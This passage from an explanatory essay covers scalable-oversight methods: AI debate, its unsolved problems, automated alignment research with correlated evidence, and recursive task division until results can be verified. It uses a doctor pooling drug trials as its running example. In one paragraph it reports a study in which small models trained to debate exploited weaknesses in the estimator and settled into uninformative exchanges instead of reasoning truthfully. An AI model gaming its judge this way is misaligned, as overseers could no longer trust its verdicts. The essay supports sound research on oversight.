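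Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how many questions have stable arguments. They prove that a question has one if enough independent evidence supports the answer, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent. If all 30 positive trials measured relapse with the same faulty test, that one fault could discredit all of them and leave the doctor without a majority. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, a plan from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

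Proving that honesty wins also doesn't guarantee that an AI will learn to be honest. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the two roles on questions about long texts. The models didn't learn to reason truthfully. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But the experiment is weak evidence of what much stronger models would do, because the starting model had only about a billion parameters and, before training, sometimes failed even to state a valid probability.

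### Parts that still need judgement

Debate and amplification both assume that a person can judge the smallest parts correctly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt this for AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research includes judging how much an experiment on a model built for testing reveals about the new model. Experts can disagree about that even when they know every detail of the experiment.

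Bowkis and colleagues say that dividing such work still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they leave open how often that is true in safety research. This standard is much more modest than the strong claim, and more practical. The doctor doesn't need every part of her review to be beyond dispute if she can judge the parts better than a finished report.

Even so, under the weakest-link rule, parts that are only slightly easier to judge may not be enough, because one mistaken verdict can decide the whole result. Combining the parts can also go wrong even when every part is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a reader first thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the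 papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the AI is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if, after the reader has finished all ten, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the risk is about 10%, or 100 times as high. Someone who checked each paper separately could approve all ten without noticing this shared weakness.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods can't combine uncertain, related judgements like these. They suggest testing new methods on problems that laypeople find hard but experts can mark.

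### Dividing until someone can verify the result

Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until someone or something can verify each result. This rule works well when the division ends in a calculation, a test that a program can run or a formal proof. They suggest asking a trusted third party, such as a certified expert or a panel, if the person who delegated the work can't verify a result.

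But the rule doesn't guarantee that the dividing will ever end, and a small difference in how well the work divides can decide whether it does. Suppose each unverifiable part is split into three, and 30% of the new parts are also unverifiable. The number of unverifiable parts then falls by a tenth each round, and on average the process ends after ten splits with 21 parts that someone can check. If 40% of the new parts are unverifiable, the number grows by a fifth each round, and after 20 rounds there are about 38 of them on average.

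Sometimes the same judgement returns each time a task is divided. The doctor has to decide whether her 40 trials are similar enough to pool. She can ask whether they used the same dose, enrolled patients of similar ages and defined relapse in the same way, and anyone can check the answers against the trial reports. If the doses differ, she has to decide whether the difference matters. She can divide that question too, by asking how the drug's effect changes with the dose and how large the differences are. The answers give her better information, but someone still has to decide how much difference is too much when putting them back together.

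If she follows the rule strictly, she can't delegate this decision. That may be the right result, since she can still delegate the 40 searches for the dose and make the decision herself. The rule is less helpful when the AI understands the question better than anyone available to check its work, which is the situation the strong claim was meant to address.

Tomašev and colleagues also discuss what to do when work is hard to verify. Open-ended research, for example, requires either expensive supervision or an AI or person with a very good record. For a matter of taste, such as a logo design, someone has to say what they want and give feedback over several rounds. The researchers also advise more caution when a mistake can't be undone. The doctor could have the AI pool the trials with and without those that used a different dose, and ask two specialists to judge separately which analysis is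 right. If both results favour the drug, she doesn't need to settle that question. If the results disagree, she knows her conclusion depends on it and can get more advice before she changes anyone's treatment.
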